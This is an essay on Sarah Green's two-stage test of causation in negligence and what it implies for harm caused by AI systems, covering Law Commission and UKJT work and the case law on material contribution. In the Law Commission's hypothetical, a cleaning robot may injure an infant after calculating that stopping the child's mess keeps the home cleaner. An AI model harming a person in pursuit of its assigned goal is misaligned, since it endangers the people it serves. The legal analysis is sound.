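# Sarah Green on causation in negligence, and what her analysis implies for harm caused by AI

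## Causation in negligence, and Sarah Green's links to the debate on AI liability

Negligence is the part of English private law under which people claim compensation from someone whose carelessness has harmed them. The carelessness must have caused the harm, and courts have struggled for decades to say what that means when an injury has more than one possible cause. Sarah Green, a professor of law at the University of Bristol, proposed a single test for all such cases in her book *Causation in Negligence* (2015). Under this test, the Necessary Breach Analysis, a court would first consider all the defendants' careless conduct together and then consider each defendant's separately.

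The same requirement now troubles lawyers who write about artificial intelligence. When an AI system hurts someone, often nobody can explain why it produced the output it did, which may make it hard for a claimant to connect the injury to any person's carelessness. Green has been close to the English debate on this, first as a Law Commissioner and later as an adviser on a major statement of the law. She seems to have published nothing that applies her own test to AI, so any conclusions about AI drawn from her book are extrapolations.

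### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a mechanic replaces a brake hose and forgets to tighten the fitting. A week later the customer's brakes fail as she approaches a junction, her car hits a wall and she breaks her wrist. To succeed in negligence, she must show that the mechanic owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by failing to take the care the law required, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. All but the last are easy to prove here.

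Causation has a factual part and a legal part. Factual causation concerns whether the breach made a difference to what happened to the claimant. Courts ordinarily decide this with the but-for test, under which the breach is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a mechanic leaves a brake fitting loose and the customer's car later slides into a wall. The court considers what would have happened if the mechanic had tightened the fitting, not if the customer had never gone to the garage. If the road was so icy that the car would have hit the wall even with perfect brakes, her claim fails, although the mechanic was careless and she was hurt.

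The court cannot know for certain what would have happened if the brakes had been sound, so it has to estimate. It uses the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, under which the claimant must show that her version is more likely than not. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance that sound brakes would have stopped the car, she has proved causation and recovers for the whole injury, not 60% of it. If the chance is 40%, she recovers nothing. Much of the pressure on this area of law comes from this all-or-nothing rule, including the argument about whether a claimant should recover for losing a chance of a better outcome when that chance was 50% or less.

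Legal causation concerns whether a factual cause counts in law. Suppose the customer manages to stop, leaves the car on the verge and walks home, and a vandal burns it during the night. But for the loose fitting, the car would have been in her drive. A court would probably still refuse to make the mechanic pay for the fire, because the vandal's deliberate act was an intervening cause that broke the "chain of causation". The harm must also be a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the breach. Injury in a crash is plainly foreseeable when brakes fail, even if nobody could have predicted that the car would hit that particular wall.

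### Green's career

Green was a software consultant at Accenture before she taught law. She lectured at the University of Birmingham from 2001 to 2010, according to the government's notice *Two Law Commissioners appointed to the Law Commission* (2019), then became Professor of the Law of Obligations at Oxford, and moved to Bristol in 2017. On 1 January 2020 she became Law Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law at the Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. Her team worked largely on digital commerce, and the Law Commission, in *Professor Penney Lewis reappointed as Commissioner*, credited it with the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 and with recommendations on digital assets and smart contracts. She left in September 2024, a few months short of a full five-year term.

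### The Law Commission's discussion paper

On 31 July 2025, ten months after Green's departure, the Law Commission published *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that surveys problems but proposes no reforms. Causation takes up less than two of its thirty pages. The paper starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. Mandagere (2026) points out in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a company also can't be vicariously liable for its AI system, in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, because that rule requires a second legal person who committed the wrong. A claimant therefore has to find a careless person or company behind the system. The Commission's main worry is that sometimes there will be none, leaving what it calls a liability gap, in which no natural or legal person is liable for the harm.

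According to the Commission, two features of AI make the but-for test harder to satisfy. Modern systems are autonomous (they complete tasks with little or no human control) and adaptive (their outputs change as they learn), and both features make them less predictable than older software. If nobody knows how or why a system produced an output, a claimant may struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct in training, developing or deploying it.

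The Commission calls this lack of explanation "opacity" and traces it to two sources. First, developers keep the details of their models secret, though a court can at least reduce this problem by ordering disclosure. Second, the systems are enormous mathematical functions, and even their designers may be unable to identify the reasons for a given output. The Commission adds that asking the model for its reasons is not reliable, because its explanation is another output of the same kind. The victim will probably need expensive expert evidence, and may not be able to get the data that the expert would need.

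How much opacity weakens a claim depends on the careless act alleged, a distinction the Commission does not draw. If a hospital uses a system that no careful hospital would have used for the task, the but-for test asks what would have happened had the hospital not used it, and the patient may be able to prove her case without knowing how the system works internally. If she instead complains that the developer skipped a test, she has to show what the test would have revealed and what the developer would have done about it, and the system's inner workings may matter a great deal for that.

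The Commission also raises legal causation. A defendant might argue that the system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause, like the vandal's fire. This argument looks weak in most cases, because the Commission describes an intervening cause as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct, and a system's output is connected with the decision to build or use it. Defendants have a more promising argument about foreseeability, which the Commission applies to an example.

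A company sells a domestic robot that cleans and does small repairs without supervision. The makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, they followed every applicable standard, and it never injured anyone in an enormous number of tests. In one home, it injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. The system may have misidentified the infant as rubbish, or it may have calculated that stopping the infant from making a mess would keep the home cleaner.

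The Commission thinks the makers probably cannot defend the claim by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. Even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. It is enough that a machine moving around the same rooms as a small child might somehow hurt the child. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, and the claim fails before causation is considered. The Commission is unsure what harm would ever be unforeseeable, given that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". If every harm from an unpredictable system is foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement no longer excludes any of these claims.

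Factual causation doesn't arise in the example, because the careful makers committed no breach. It would arise if, unlike in the Commission's paper, the makers had carelessly left out a series of trials with crawling infants. If the robot mistook the infant for rubbish, those trials would probably have exposed the fault, and the makers would have corrected it before selling anything. But if the injury came from a calculation about keeping the house clean, a few hours of trials might have shown nothing wrong. The infant's lawyers would have to prove that the trials would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and nobody knows which explanation is true. The robot's opacity could therefore defeat the claim even though the makers were plainly careless.

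The infant might not need to prove negligence, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Act applies to AI built into physical goods such as robots but is unlikely to cover pure software. So the gap is wider for a chatbot than for the machine in the Commission's example.

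The Commission asks whether a particular liability gap is unsatisfactory, given the purposes for which private law imposes liability. It does not assume that every gap needs filling, and the law already leaves many losses uncompensated. A driver who is going slowly and paying attention may still hit a child who runs out between parked cars, and if nobody was careless, nobody is liable in negligence. The Commission's approach seems right, and it separates the two versions of the robot case. Negligence law is working as designed when careful makers escape liability, but the result is much harder to defend when careless makers escape it because their product is too complicated for anyone to explain.

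The paper cites none of Green's work. On legal causation, its endnotes cite a 2024 chapter by S Steel, "Legal Causation and AI", but misprint the name as "Steele". The paper does not discuss lost chances or material contribution, the doctrine for a breach that played a more than negligible part in an injury with several causes. Both would have been useful for the Commission's own examples. In one, a medical diagnosis system is handled by a foundation model developer, a contractor, a data company and a healthcare provider, any of which might have been careless. In another, a doctor rejects a system's recommendation to treat a tumour, and the patient's prospects may have been poor whatever the doctor did.

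Some of this is because the Commission intended the paper to be short and general. The omission of Green's work does not imply a judgement on it, and the paper should not be taken to reflect her views. Her old post had no permanent holder at the time. David Hertzell was leading the team on an interim basis, and her successor, Solène Rowan, took office only on 8 September 2025, as the Law Commission announced.

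### The UKJT's Legal Statement

Green's documented connection with AI liability is through a different body, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. It is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who is the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. The UKJT publishes "legal statements" on how existing law applies to new technology, and its earlier ones dealt with cryptoassets and digital securities. It set up a subcommittee on harm caused by AI in December 2024, consulted on a draft statement in January and February 2026, and published the final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026.

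Six barristers wrote the Statement: Matthew Lavy KC, who led the team, with Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce lists Green among the eight experts they consulted, but does not say what each expert contributed. Her professional biography, Chambers' *About Sarah Green*, is no more specific, recording that she sits on the Taskforce and "contributed to" the work on AI harms. These sources therefore don't justify attributing the Statement's positions to her. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Law Commission's discussion paper, was also one of the eight experts.

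Her other public appearances on AI provide little information about her views on liability. In May 2023 she was a commentator at an Oxford colloquium on AI and the rule of law, which was not about liability. LawtechUK's *Generative AI* event page lists her as chair of a January 2024 panel, held while she was still a commissioner, on how English law can best respond to generative AI. The recent publications on the University of Bristol's *Professor Sarah Green* page are about smart contracts, digital assets and employment law, apart from a general textbook on tort.

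The 130-page Statement covers unintentional harm. It is not binding, and it addresses only the law as it stands. Lavy told the Law Gazette that its drafters had "deliberately avoided" any opinion on what the law should be. Judges may well still take notice of it, because of who chairs the Taskforce and because, according to Whittaker, courts and practitioners have often cited the earlier statements. Whittaker calls the new one authoritative, but he was himself one of the eight experts.

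It concludes that English common law can already deal with harm caused by AI. The drafters find "no conceptual reason" not to apply the principles of negligence to AI failures, though they accept that no court appears to have done so yet. They expect a careless user of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm, and think the developer of a narrowly targeted application probably would be too. The developer of a general-purpose foundation model is unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for harm from uses it could not foresee.

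The drafters are less concerned about causation than the Law Commission was. They think that the but-for test works for AI in general, and that in many cases the system's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. Lavy explained at the launch that, in practice, a user has nearly always decided to deploy the system, and that decision is usually the cause of the harm. This reasoning fits the hospital that should never have used its system, but it helps much less with the skipped trials, where the complaint is about something the developer failed to find out.

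The drafters look to expert evidence in such cases. An expert can examine the prompts, vary them and test how the system arrived at its output, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Statement. Nobody can rerun the crash in the case of the customer with the broken wrist, but an expert may be able to run an AI system a thousand times with the missing safeguard in place and count how often the harm recurs. The claimant only has to show a probability above 50%, so this count could be enough even if nobody can explain the output. The test requires the developer to have kept the same version of the system and a record of its inputs, which is less likely if the system goes on learning after its release.

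During consultation, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) warned that injured people could be left without redress if courts treat a system's learning something new as an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation. Whittaker's summary of the final text suggests that the drafters do not expect this. Developers and deployers are likely to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.

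Lavy described the causation gap as more theoretical than real, but also said that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases". The Taskforce exists to promote English law, so its confidence that the law can cope is unsurprising. That confidence rests partly on the exceptions to the but-for test that judges have already made for other injuries with obscure or multiple causes, such as mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The drafters expect judges to turn to these exceptions where the test fails. Green's book set out to bring those same cases under a single test.

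## Factual causation: Green's test of the necessary breach

In *Causation in Negligence by Sarah Green*, a review of Green's book, Chan (2015) observes that courts have developed "an array of tests with seemingly no coherence". Green keeps the but-for idea, but when a court imagines the world without the wrong, her test begins by removing every breach, while the ordinary test removes only one defendant's.

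### The two stages

At stage one of the Necessary Breach Analysis, a court asks whether, more likely than not, some defendant's breach of duty "changed the normal course of events", so that damage occurred "which would not otherwise have done so when it did". At stage two, the court asks about each defendant separately: "Was the effect of this defendant's breach operative when the damage occurred?" A defendant has caused the damage only if both answers are yes.

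The normal course of events is what would have happened if nobody had breached a duty to the claimant. The damage can be part of a larger harm, so a defendant who made an existing injury worse may be liable for the worsening. The words "when it did" cover anyone who hastens a harm that would have happened anyway, such as a doctor whose mistake kills a dying patient a month early.

Three principles go with the stages. A defendant is liable only if its breach made a difference to what happened to the claimant, and it is liable only for that difference. It must also take the claimant as it finds her, even if she is unusually vulnerable (the "eggshell skull" rule). *Performance Cars v Abraham* (1962) illustrates the second principle. A careless driver hit a Rolls-Royce that already needed a respray after an earlier collision, and the Court of Appeal held that he did not have to pay for the respray.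 The eggshell skull rule helps claimants. For example, if a mechanic carelessly causes a bump that would only bruise most people, but it breaks the wrist of a customer with brittle bones, the mechanic must pay for the broken wrist.

### Two hunters, a poisoned coffee and a set of bad brakes

Two hunters carelessly fire at the same moment and both hit a walker. Either wound would have killed him. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several independent factors, each enough alone, produce the same harm at the same time. The but-for test gives the absurd result that neither hunter caused the death, because the walker would have died anyway from the other's bullet. At stage one of Green's test, the court imagines that neither hunter fired, and the walker lives. At stage two, it finds that both wounds were affecting him when he died, so both hunters are liable.

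The test's name is slightly misleading here. Neither hunter's breach was necessary, since the walker would have died even if only one of them had been in breach. The death required only that there be at least one breach. Stage one therefore gives the right answer only if "a defendant's breach" means any breach at all.

Suppose that a café carelessly lets a lethal poison into a man's coffee. He drinks it and steps outside, where a careless motorcyclist runs him over and kills him before the poison has any effect. If the court asks only whether the man would have died anyway, the but-for test again lets off both defendants, because each can say that the other's carelessness would have killed him. On Green's analysis, stage one is satisfied because the man would have lived if both had been careful. Only the motorcyclist's breach satisfies stage two. The poison is a pre-empted factor, which,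 in Chan's summary of Green's view, exposes the victim to a risk that never materialises.

That settles who is liable but not how much they should pay. If the motorcyclist pays only for the difference he personally made, he pays for the hour or so of life that the poison would have left the man, and the family gets almost nothing from the two wrongdoers. To avoid this, a court would have to compare what happened with a world in which nobody was careless, as in stage one.

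The third example is a real case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co v Adams*, decided by the Supreme Court of Alabama in 1928. A company hired out a car with faulty brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without applying them. Under the but-for test, each defendant escapes liability because of the other's carelessness. Good brakes would not have prevented the accident, because the driver did not use them, and nor would pressing the pedal, because the brakes did not work.

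At stage one, a careful driver in a sound car would have stopped, so the pedestrian's injury depended on a breach. At stage two, the faulty brakes had no effect because the driver never used them. The driver's failure to brake pre-empted them, and only the driver is liable. This is less obvious than in the coffee example. The hire company's lawyers will say that the car kept moving because nobody pressed the pedal, but the driver's lawyers could reply that pressing it would have achieved nothing. The usual answer is that braking starts with the pedal, and the sequence never got as far as the defect. That's plausible, but it relies heavily on the word "operative", which does not explain why the order of events should decide the matter.

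### Comparison with the NESS test

The best-known alternative is the NESS test, which Richard Wright set out in 1985. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose own test was largely identical, and to the philosopher J. L. Mackie. It recommends the NESS test to the Scottish courts.

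The walker's position, his lack of armour and the first hunter's bullet were together enough to kill him, even leaving out the second bullet. Without the first bullet, the other two conditions would not have been enough, so the first shot is a cause under this test. The same reasoning makes the second shot a cause. The poison in the coffee fails the test because any set of conditions that would make it lethal has to include the man's staying alive long enough for it to act, and he did not.

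So the two tests agree about the hunters and the coffee. They part company when one of the competing causes is innocent. Suppose that a careless camper's fire and a fire started by lightning reach a house together, and either would have destroyed it. Wright's test makes the camper's fire a cause, since it belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the lightning. Under Green's, the court removes every breach and the house still burns down. The camper made no difference to the owner's normal course of events and is not liable. (Where there are more sources, Green counts the tortious ones against the innocent ones.)

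Green avoids NESS because she is interested in causation only so far as it matters legally. According to Chan, she wants to do without "detailed philosophical and theoretical hand-wringing". Her test is easier to explain to a judge, but the camper's case shows that the two tests also differ in substance. A court using NESS would at least start by recognising that the camper helped to burn down the house, though it would still have to decide whether the owner should recover for a house that was doomed anyway.

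### Why Green merges factual and legal causation

Courts commonly treat factual and legal causation as separate steps, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Sunny Metal v Ng* (2007). Green deals with both in stage two. A breach is no longer operative if a later event has ended its effect, and it must lead to damage of a reasonably foreseeable type. When the vandal burns the car with the loose brake fitting, the mechanic's breach passes stage one but fails stage two.

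Her reasons are practical. She thinks it is inefficient to pursue a causal inquiry that turns out to be legally irrelevant, and that a separate factual step only postpones the question the judge must answer. She also thinks splitting the exercise underestimates judges. Chan notes that she does not abandon the separation entirely, because stage one still requires a factual link between some breach and the harm.

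The merger can make a judge's reasons unclear. A pathologist can give evidence that the poison had not yet acted, but no expert can settle whether a vandal's crime should relieve a mechanic of liability, because that is a judgement about responsibility. If a judge says only that a breach was "not operative", the losing side may not know whether it lost on the facts or on a judgement of that kind. Wright keeps the factual inquiry separate for this sort of reason.

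Jane Stapleton does too, though she divides the subject differently. In *Unnecessary Causes*, she first asks whether a breach contributed to the injury, which it can do without having been necessary. Suppose that ten kilograms of a chemical will kill the fish in a river, and three factories each carelessly release five. No single release was necessary or sufficient, but each contributed to a mechanism that was, in her word, "over-subscribed". She then asks whether the injury counts as damage, compared with where the victim would have been without any tortious conduct. That comparison is very close to Green's stage one. Green and Stapleton would probably agree on many results, including the camper's, but Stapleton's version explains that result better. On her account, the camper contributed to the fire, but the owner was no worse off because of it.

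In *Proof of Causation in Tort Law* (2015), Sandy Steel, who also wrote the chapter on AI that the Law Commission cited, draws a different distinction, between what causation is and how a claimant may prove it. Green's test builds the standard of proof into stage one. This causes no problem when the facts are known. But suppose that only one of the hunters' bullets hit the walker and nobody can tell whose. Stage one is easily met, since a careless shot certainly killed him, but stage two has an answer that nobody can discover. The difficulty is now ignorance of the facts rather than overdetermination, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

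The comparative lawyer Marta Infantino objects to searching for a single formula at all. Her objection has some merit. A formula may fit every case because its key term is loose enough to allow whatever answer a judge already finds fair, and *Saunders* suggests that "operative" is somewhat loose in this way. But the first stage of Green's test is strict enough to rule out the camper's liability whether or not that result seems fair.

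### Applying the stages to AI

The following AI cases are extrapolations from Green's two stages, and she might decide them differently.

Suppose that two AI systems from different companies control two drugs for the same hospital patient. Both companies left out a check that a careful developer would have included and that would have blocked any dangerous dose. Each system orders a lethal dose at the same moment, and the pumps deliver both. As in the hunters' case, each company can say that the other's drug would have killed the patient, so neither company's breach is a cause under the but-for test. Green's stage one is satisfied because the patient would have survived if both companies had included the check, and stage two is satisfied because both drugs were acting on her when she died, so both companies are liable. If the log shows that one dose killed her before the other pump started,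 the second company is not liable, just as the café was not.

The result changes if one of the companies had taken every reasonable precaution and its system still made the fatal error. The careful company has committed no breach, so its lethal dose stays in place at stage one, like the lightning, and the patient still dies. The careless company therefore escapes liability, although under NESS its dose would still be a cause. This difference matters more for AI than for hunting, because a complicated system can go badly wrong even when everyone who built it was careful. Green's test would therefore give a defendant a reason to look for a blameless malfunction in someone else's system.

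In practice, two systems that made the same mistake in the same second would probably share a component, such as a foundation model that both companies had licensed. If the supplier's carelessness caused the error in both, the ordinary but-for test is enough to establish factual causation against the supplier, and Green's test isn't needed. The patient's family would still have to show that the supplier owed the patient a duty of care.

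*Saunders* also has a close equivalent. A hospital has software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Because its developer was careless, the software would have missed a particular patient's sepsis. The clinician carelessly never opened it, and the patient died. If only one of them had taken care, the clinician would still have seen no warning. At stage one, the court asks whether treatment would probably have saved the patient if the software had worked and the clinician had been attentive. If so, the clinician's omission was operative at stage two, but the software's defect was not, because its output never reached anyone.

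On slightly different facts, the developer's breach could be a cause of the harm. If the software was supposed to send warnings to the clinician's phone, the absence of a warning may have reassured her, so that the defect was affecting the patient all along. Or she may have stopped opening the software because months of false alarms had taught her that it was useless. If careless design caused the false alarms, that carelessness affected the patient through her, and the developer could not rely on her failure to look.

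Green's test does not apply to the Law Commission's domestic robot, because both stages begin with a breach, and the robot's makers were careful and did not commit one. If no other rule makes someone liable, the risk of harm "lies where it falls", in the words of the Legal Statement, as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

### Opacity as a problem of proof

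At stage one, a court asks what would have happened if the defendants had taken care, not why the AI system acted as it did. Sometimes the court can answer this without examining the model. If a careful developer would have put a fixed upper limit on every dose, the limit would have blocked the lethal order regardless of why the system made it. If a careful developer would instead have trained the system on data from more varied patients, the family has to show how that other system would have behaved, even though no such system exists.

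The same goes for the robot if its makers were careless. The infant's lawyers would do better to complain that the robot lacked a sensor to cut the power when it touched a person than to rely on the skipped trials. The sensor would have worked whether the robot mistook the infant for rubbish or was protecting the carpet. But the lawyers must also show that a careful maker would have fitted one, so they can't simply pick the precaution that is easiest to prove.

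According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT accepts that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened, but considers such problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. Mills & Reeve report that the UKJT's main practical suggestion is to have experts rerun the system under varied conditions.

Such reruns can produce useful numbers, but the relevant number is easy to get wrong. Suppose that an expert runs the dosing system 10,000 times without the missing safeguard and gets 30 lethal orders, then 10,000 times with it and gets 10. A lethal order is very rare either way, but that doesn't matter, because one has already happened. What matters is how many of the lethal orders the safeguard would have prevented. If *a* is the rate of harm without the safeguard and *b* the rate with it, the share is

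(*a* − *b*) / *a*

which here is 20 out of 30, or about 67%. That is above 50%, so the claimant has proved her case. If the safeguard had only reduced the count from 30 to 20, the share would be 33% and she would lose, although the safeguard plainly made the system safer. The calculation assumes that the safeguard never creates a harm that would not otherwise have happened, and that the runs resemble what happened to her.

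That second assumption will often cause trouble. CMS's *How should the law respond when AI causes harm?* (2026) notes that the UKJT's draft treated an unpredictable relationship between input and output as one of the characteristics of AI. If identical inputs can produce different outputs, a single rerun proves very little, and an expert needs many. This is easy for a chatbot with a saved prompt. It is much harder for a household robot, whose inputs included the light in the room and the way an infant was crawling. No one can rerun a system that the developer should have trained but didn't. An expert could train a substitute, but this would be expensive, and the two sides would then argue about whether it was the right substitute.

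Claimants also need access to the system. APIL, responding to the draft Statement, gave the example of a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but probably not the software, and this matters most before proceedings begin, when she is deciding whether she has a claim. A court can order disclosure later, but that is little help if her lawyer won't take the case without an expert's report. The UKJT may be right that these difficulties are not new in kind, but it is less clear that they are no more severe than before, at least for an individual suing a large developer. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was also less confident in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warning that gaps in regulation would leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

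Where proof is impossible, the drafters rely on the exceptions for industrial disease. According to a passage Mandagere quotes, scientific impossibility "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way".

### Presumptions in place of proof

Legislators can deal with opacity more directly by changing who has to prove what. The EU did this in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software as a product in its own right and, like the Consumer Protection Act, requires no proof of carelessness. Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) explains that the Directive helps consumers with rebuttable presumptions about defect and causation, which a court accepts unless the producer disproves them.

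Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* lists three situations in which the court will presume that a product was defective: the manufacturer failed to disclose relevant information when it had to, the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Under the Directive, the court also presumes causation when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from the defect. Another presumption is aimed at opaque technology. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it.

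Under such rules, the infant's lawyers would not have to find out what the robot was doing. They could argue that a cleaning robot that injures a child in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned, and leave the makers to prove otherwise. It would not matter whether the makers had been careful, so these rules could cover even the Law Commission's version of the case, where Green's test does not help. The rules would not help with a claim against a hospital that carelessly used somebody else's system, which would still be in negligence.

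EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive, which covers only products that reach the market after that date. CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland will adopt it by the same date. England and Wales still have the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which probably does not cover pure software. According to the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), insurers, industry and consumer groups have told the Commission that the regime needs reform.

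The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. The provisional proposals on its *Product liability* page would extend the definition of a product to software and AI systems, however the producer supplies them. They include a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The list of key proposals includes no presumption of causation, so a claimant might get help in proving that an AI system was defective but still have to prove that the defect harmed her. The Commission would also keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One defence protects a producer when the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow it to discover the defect, and the makers of an opaque AI system would try to use it.

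The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Until Parliament acts on that report, most people in England and Wales who are injured by a purely software system will need to prove negligence, unless they can rely on a contract.

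## Several causes at once: material contribution and increased risk

In industrial disease cases, judges have developed two doctrines for claimants whose injuries had several causes. One covers a breach that materially contributed to the injury, and the other a breach that materially increased the risk of it. Green accepts some of the results but explains them differently from the judges, and on her account neither doctrine dispenses with the but-for idea.

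### Dust from two sources

John Wardlaw, a steel dresser in a foundry, developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from breathing in silica dust. Most of the dust probably came from pneumatic hammers, for which his employers were not at fault. The rest came from swing grinders, whose dust extractors the employers had failed to maintain. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the employers liable.

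A lower-court judge had asked which source was the more probable cause and had chosen the hammers. Lord Reid thought this was the wrong question because, on the medical evidence, the disease came from all the dust that had gradually built up in Wardlaw's lungs. It was enough that the dust from the grinders had made a material contribution, meaning one that was more than negligible.

According to Chan, Green requires that the factors in such a case acted on the claimant at the same time and that nobody can isolate their physical effects. The breach must still have been necessary for the injury to occur as and when it did. The breach can meet this requirement by partly causing an indivisible injury or by causing part of a divisible one.

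An injury is divisible if different parts of it have different causes. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, is an example, because more dust makes it worse. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a man with asbestosis sued an employer responsible for about half of his exposure. The Court of Appeal upheld a 25% reduction in his damages and would have accepted 50%. Mesothelioma is indivisible, because extra asbestos makes a person more likely to get the cancer but does not make the cancer worse. An expert may be able to say that one employer supplied 30% of the dust, but cannot attribute 30% of the tumour to that employer.

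Judges now regard pneumoconiosis as divisible. Wardlaw received full damages only because his employers never argued that they should pay for just part of his disease.

Bailey (2018), in *‘Material contribution’ after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, uses evidence from the original court papers to argue against reading *Bonnington* as an exception to the but-for test, as many lawyers do. Wardlaw's chest X-rays in 1948 and 1949 showed no disease, and he learned that he had it in May 1950. If the disease appears once enough dust has accumulated, he would have reached that point later without the dust from the grinders, or perhaps never. The breach was therefore a but-for cause of the disease he had in 1950. This supports Green, whose stage one asks whether the damage would have occurred "when it did".

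### A delayed operation in Bermuda

Kamal Williams went to a Bermuda hospital with abdominal pain at 11.17 one morning in May 2011. The staff carelessly failed to treat his scan as urgent, and surgeons did not operate until about 21.30. By then his appendix had ruptured, and sepsis had injured his heart and lungs.

The trial judge found that the rupture began at about 15.19, and that a careful hospital would have operated between 17.15 and 19.10. So even with proper care, the sepsis would have developed for two to four hours. The delay added at least two hours and twenty minutes. The judge thought prompt surgery might have prevented the complications, but he was not satisfied that it probably would have. He awarded $2,000 for the extra pain. Bermuda's Court of Appeal reversed his decision on causation, and the award rose to $60,000.

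The hospital board appealed to the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, and lost. In *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, Lord Toulson (2016) reasoned that the sepsis was a single continuous process, like the accumulation of dust in *Bonnington*. The court inferred that the hospital's negligence had materially contributed to that process, and therefore to the injury. It made no difference that the negligence came after a period in which the hospital was not at fault.

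At paragraph 31, Toulson quoted what Green had "succinctly observed" about damages in her book. She wrote that, where possible, defendants should pay only for the part of the damage to which they can be causally linked, but that a defendant who has caused or contributed to an indivisible injury pays for all of it, whatever else contributed.

In an article published the same year, which Bailey summarises, Green argued that the claim should have failed because Williams had not established but-for causation. She called the actual result "potentially disastrous for medical practitioners, their insurers and the NHS". Her own test leads to the same conclusion. The hospital's breach was the only one, so at stage one the court asks whether Williams would probably have avoided the complications without the delay. The trial judge had not been persuaded that he would. The passage Toulson quoted is about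 how much a defendant should pay once a court has found that its breach was a cause, so it does not help decide whether the hospital's breach was one.

Bailey defends the decision as an ordinary application of the but-for test. An appeal court may draw its own inferences from the facts, and in his view the Privy Council inferred that the earlier sepsis would not have been enough to cause the complications. Toulson's comments on *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008) support this reading. In that case, a hospital patient was too weak to avoid inhaling her own vomit, partly because of careless treatment and partly because of an illness that was nobody's fault. The Court of Appeal had said it was modifying the but-for test, but Toulson thought the patient satisfied the ordinary test because her total weakness had caused the harm.

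Bailey is probably right about what the Privy Council believed it was doing, but it is less clear that the facts justified the inference. The hospital's lawyers had told the court that nobody knew how much sepsis was needed to cause the injury, and the judgment does not address this. Green therefore has the better argument about the result, although she and Bailey both think a claimant should normally have to satisfy some form of but-for test.

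The English Court of Appeal has since taken the opposite view. In *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), Holmes blamed his Parkinson's disease on a solvent he had used at work. The court treated material contribution as an exception to the but-for test and held that it covers indivisible diseases. Holmes still lost, because he could not show that the solvent had contributed to his disease. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025) criticises the court for blurring the distinction between contributing to an injury and increasing the risk of one.

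Lord Justice Stuart-Smith imagined a patient with 100 units of the relevant brain cells, whose disease came from losing 70 of them. If the solvent had destroyed 35, he thought, a court could easily find a material contribution. But if 70 is the minimum loss that causes the disease, the patient would not have developed it without the solvent, and the but-for test already gives the right answer. An exception to that test matters only if the other losses were enough to cause the disease, for example if the patient had lost 95 units, 20 of them to the solvent. If nobody was at fault for the other 75, the claim would fail Green's test.

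*Holmes* may not settle the question, which CMS's *Causation of indivisible diseases* predicts will eventually reach the Supreme Court. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal has more recently insisted on narrow limits to the doctrine and warned against substituting it for the but-for test.

### Increased risk and the counting rule

In *Bonnington*, the court knew that both sources of dust had contributed to the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. Medical science could not establish whose asbestos had triggered the cancer. Each employer could argue that another employer's asbestos was probably responsible, so every claim would have failed. The House of Lords decided, openly as a matter of policy, that it was enough for an employer's breach to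 have materially increased the risk.

Green requires more than a shortage of evidence in this kind of case. It must be impossible to discover which source was responsible because, in Chan's summary, "we are not even sure of what we cannot know". It must also be more likely than not that some breach made a difference. Since nobody can measure what each source did, Green counts the sources, and the claimant succeeds at stage one if the tortious sources outnumber the innocent ones.

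| Case | Tortious sources | Innocent sources | Result in court | Result under Green's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972) | 1 | 1 | Claimant won | Claimant loses |
| *Fairchild* (2002) | More than 1 | 0 | Claimants won | Claimants win |
| *Barker v Corus* (2006) | 2 | 1 | Claimant won | Claimant wins |
| *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) | 1 | 1 | Claimant won | Claimant loses |

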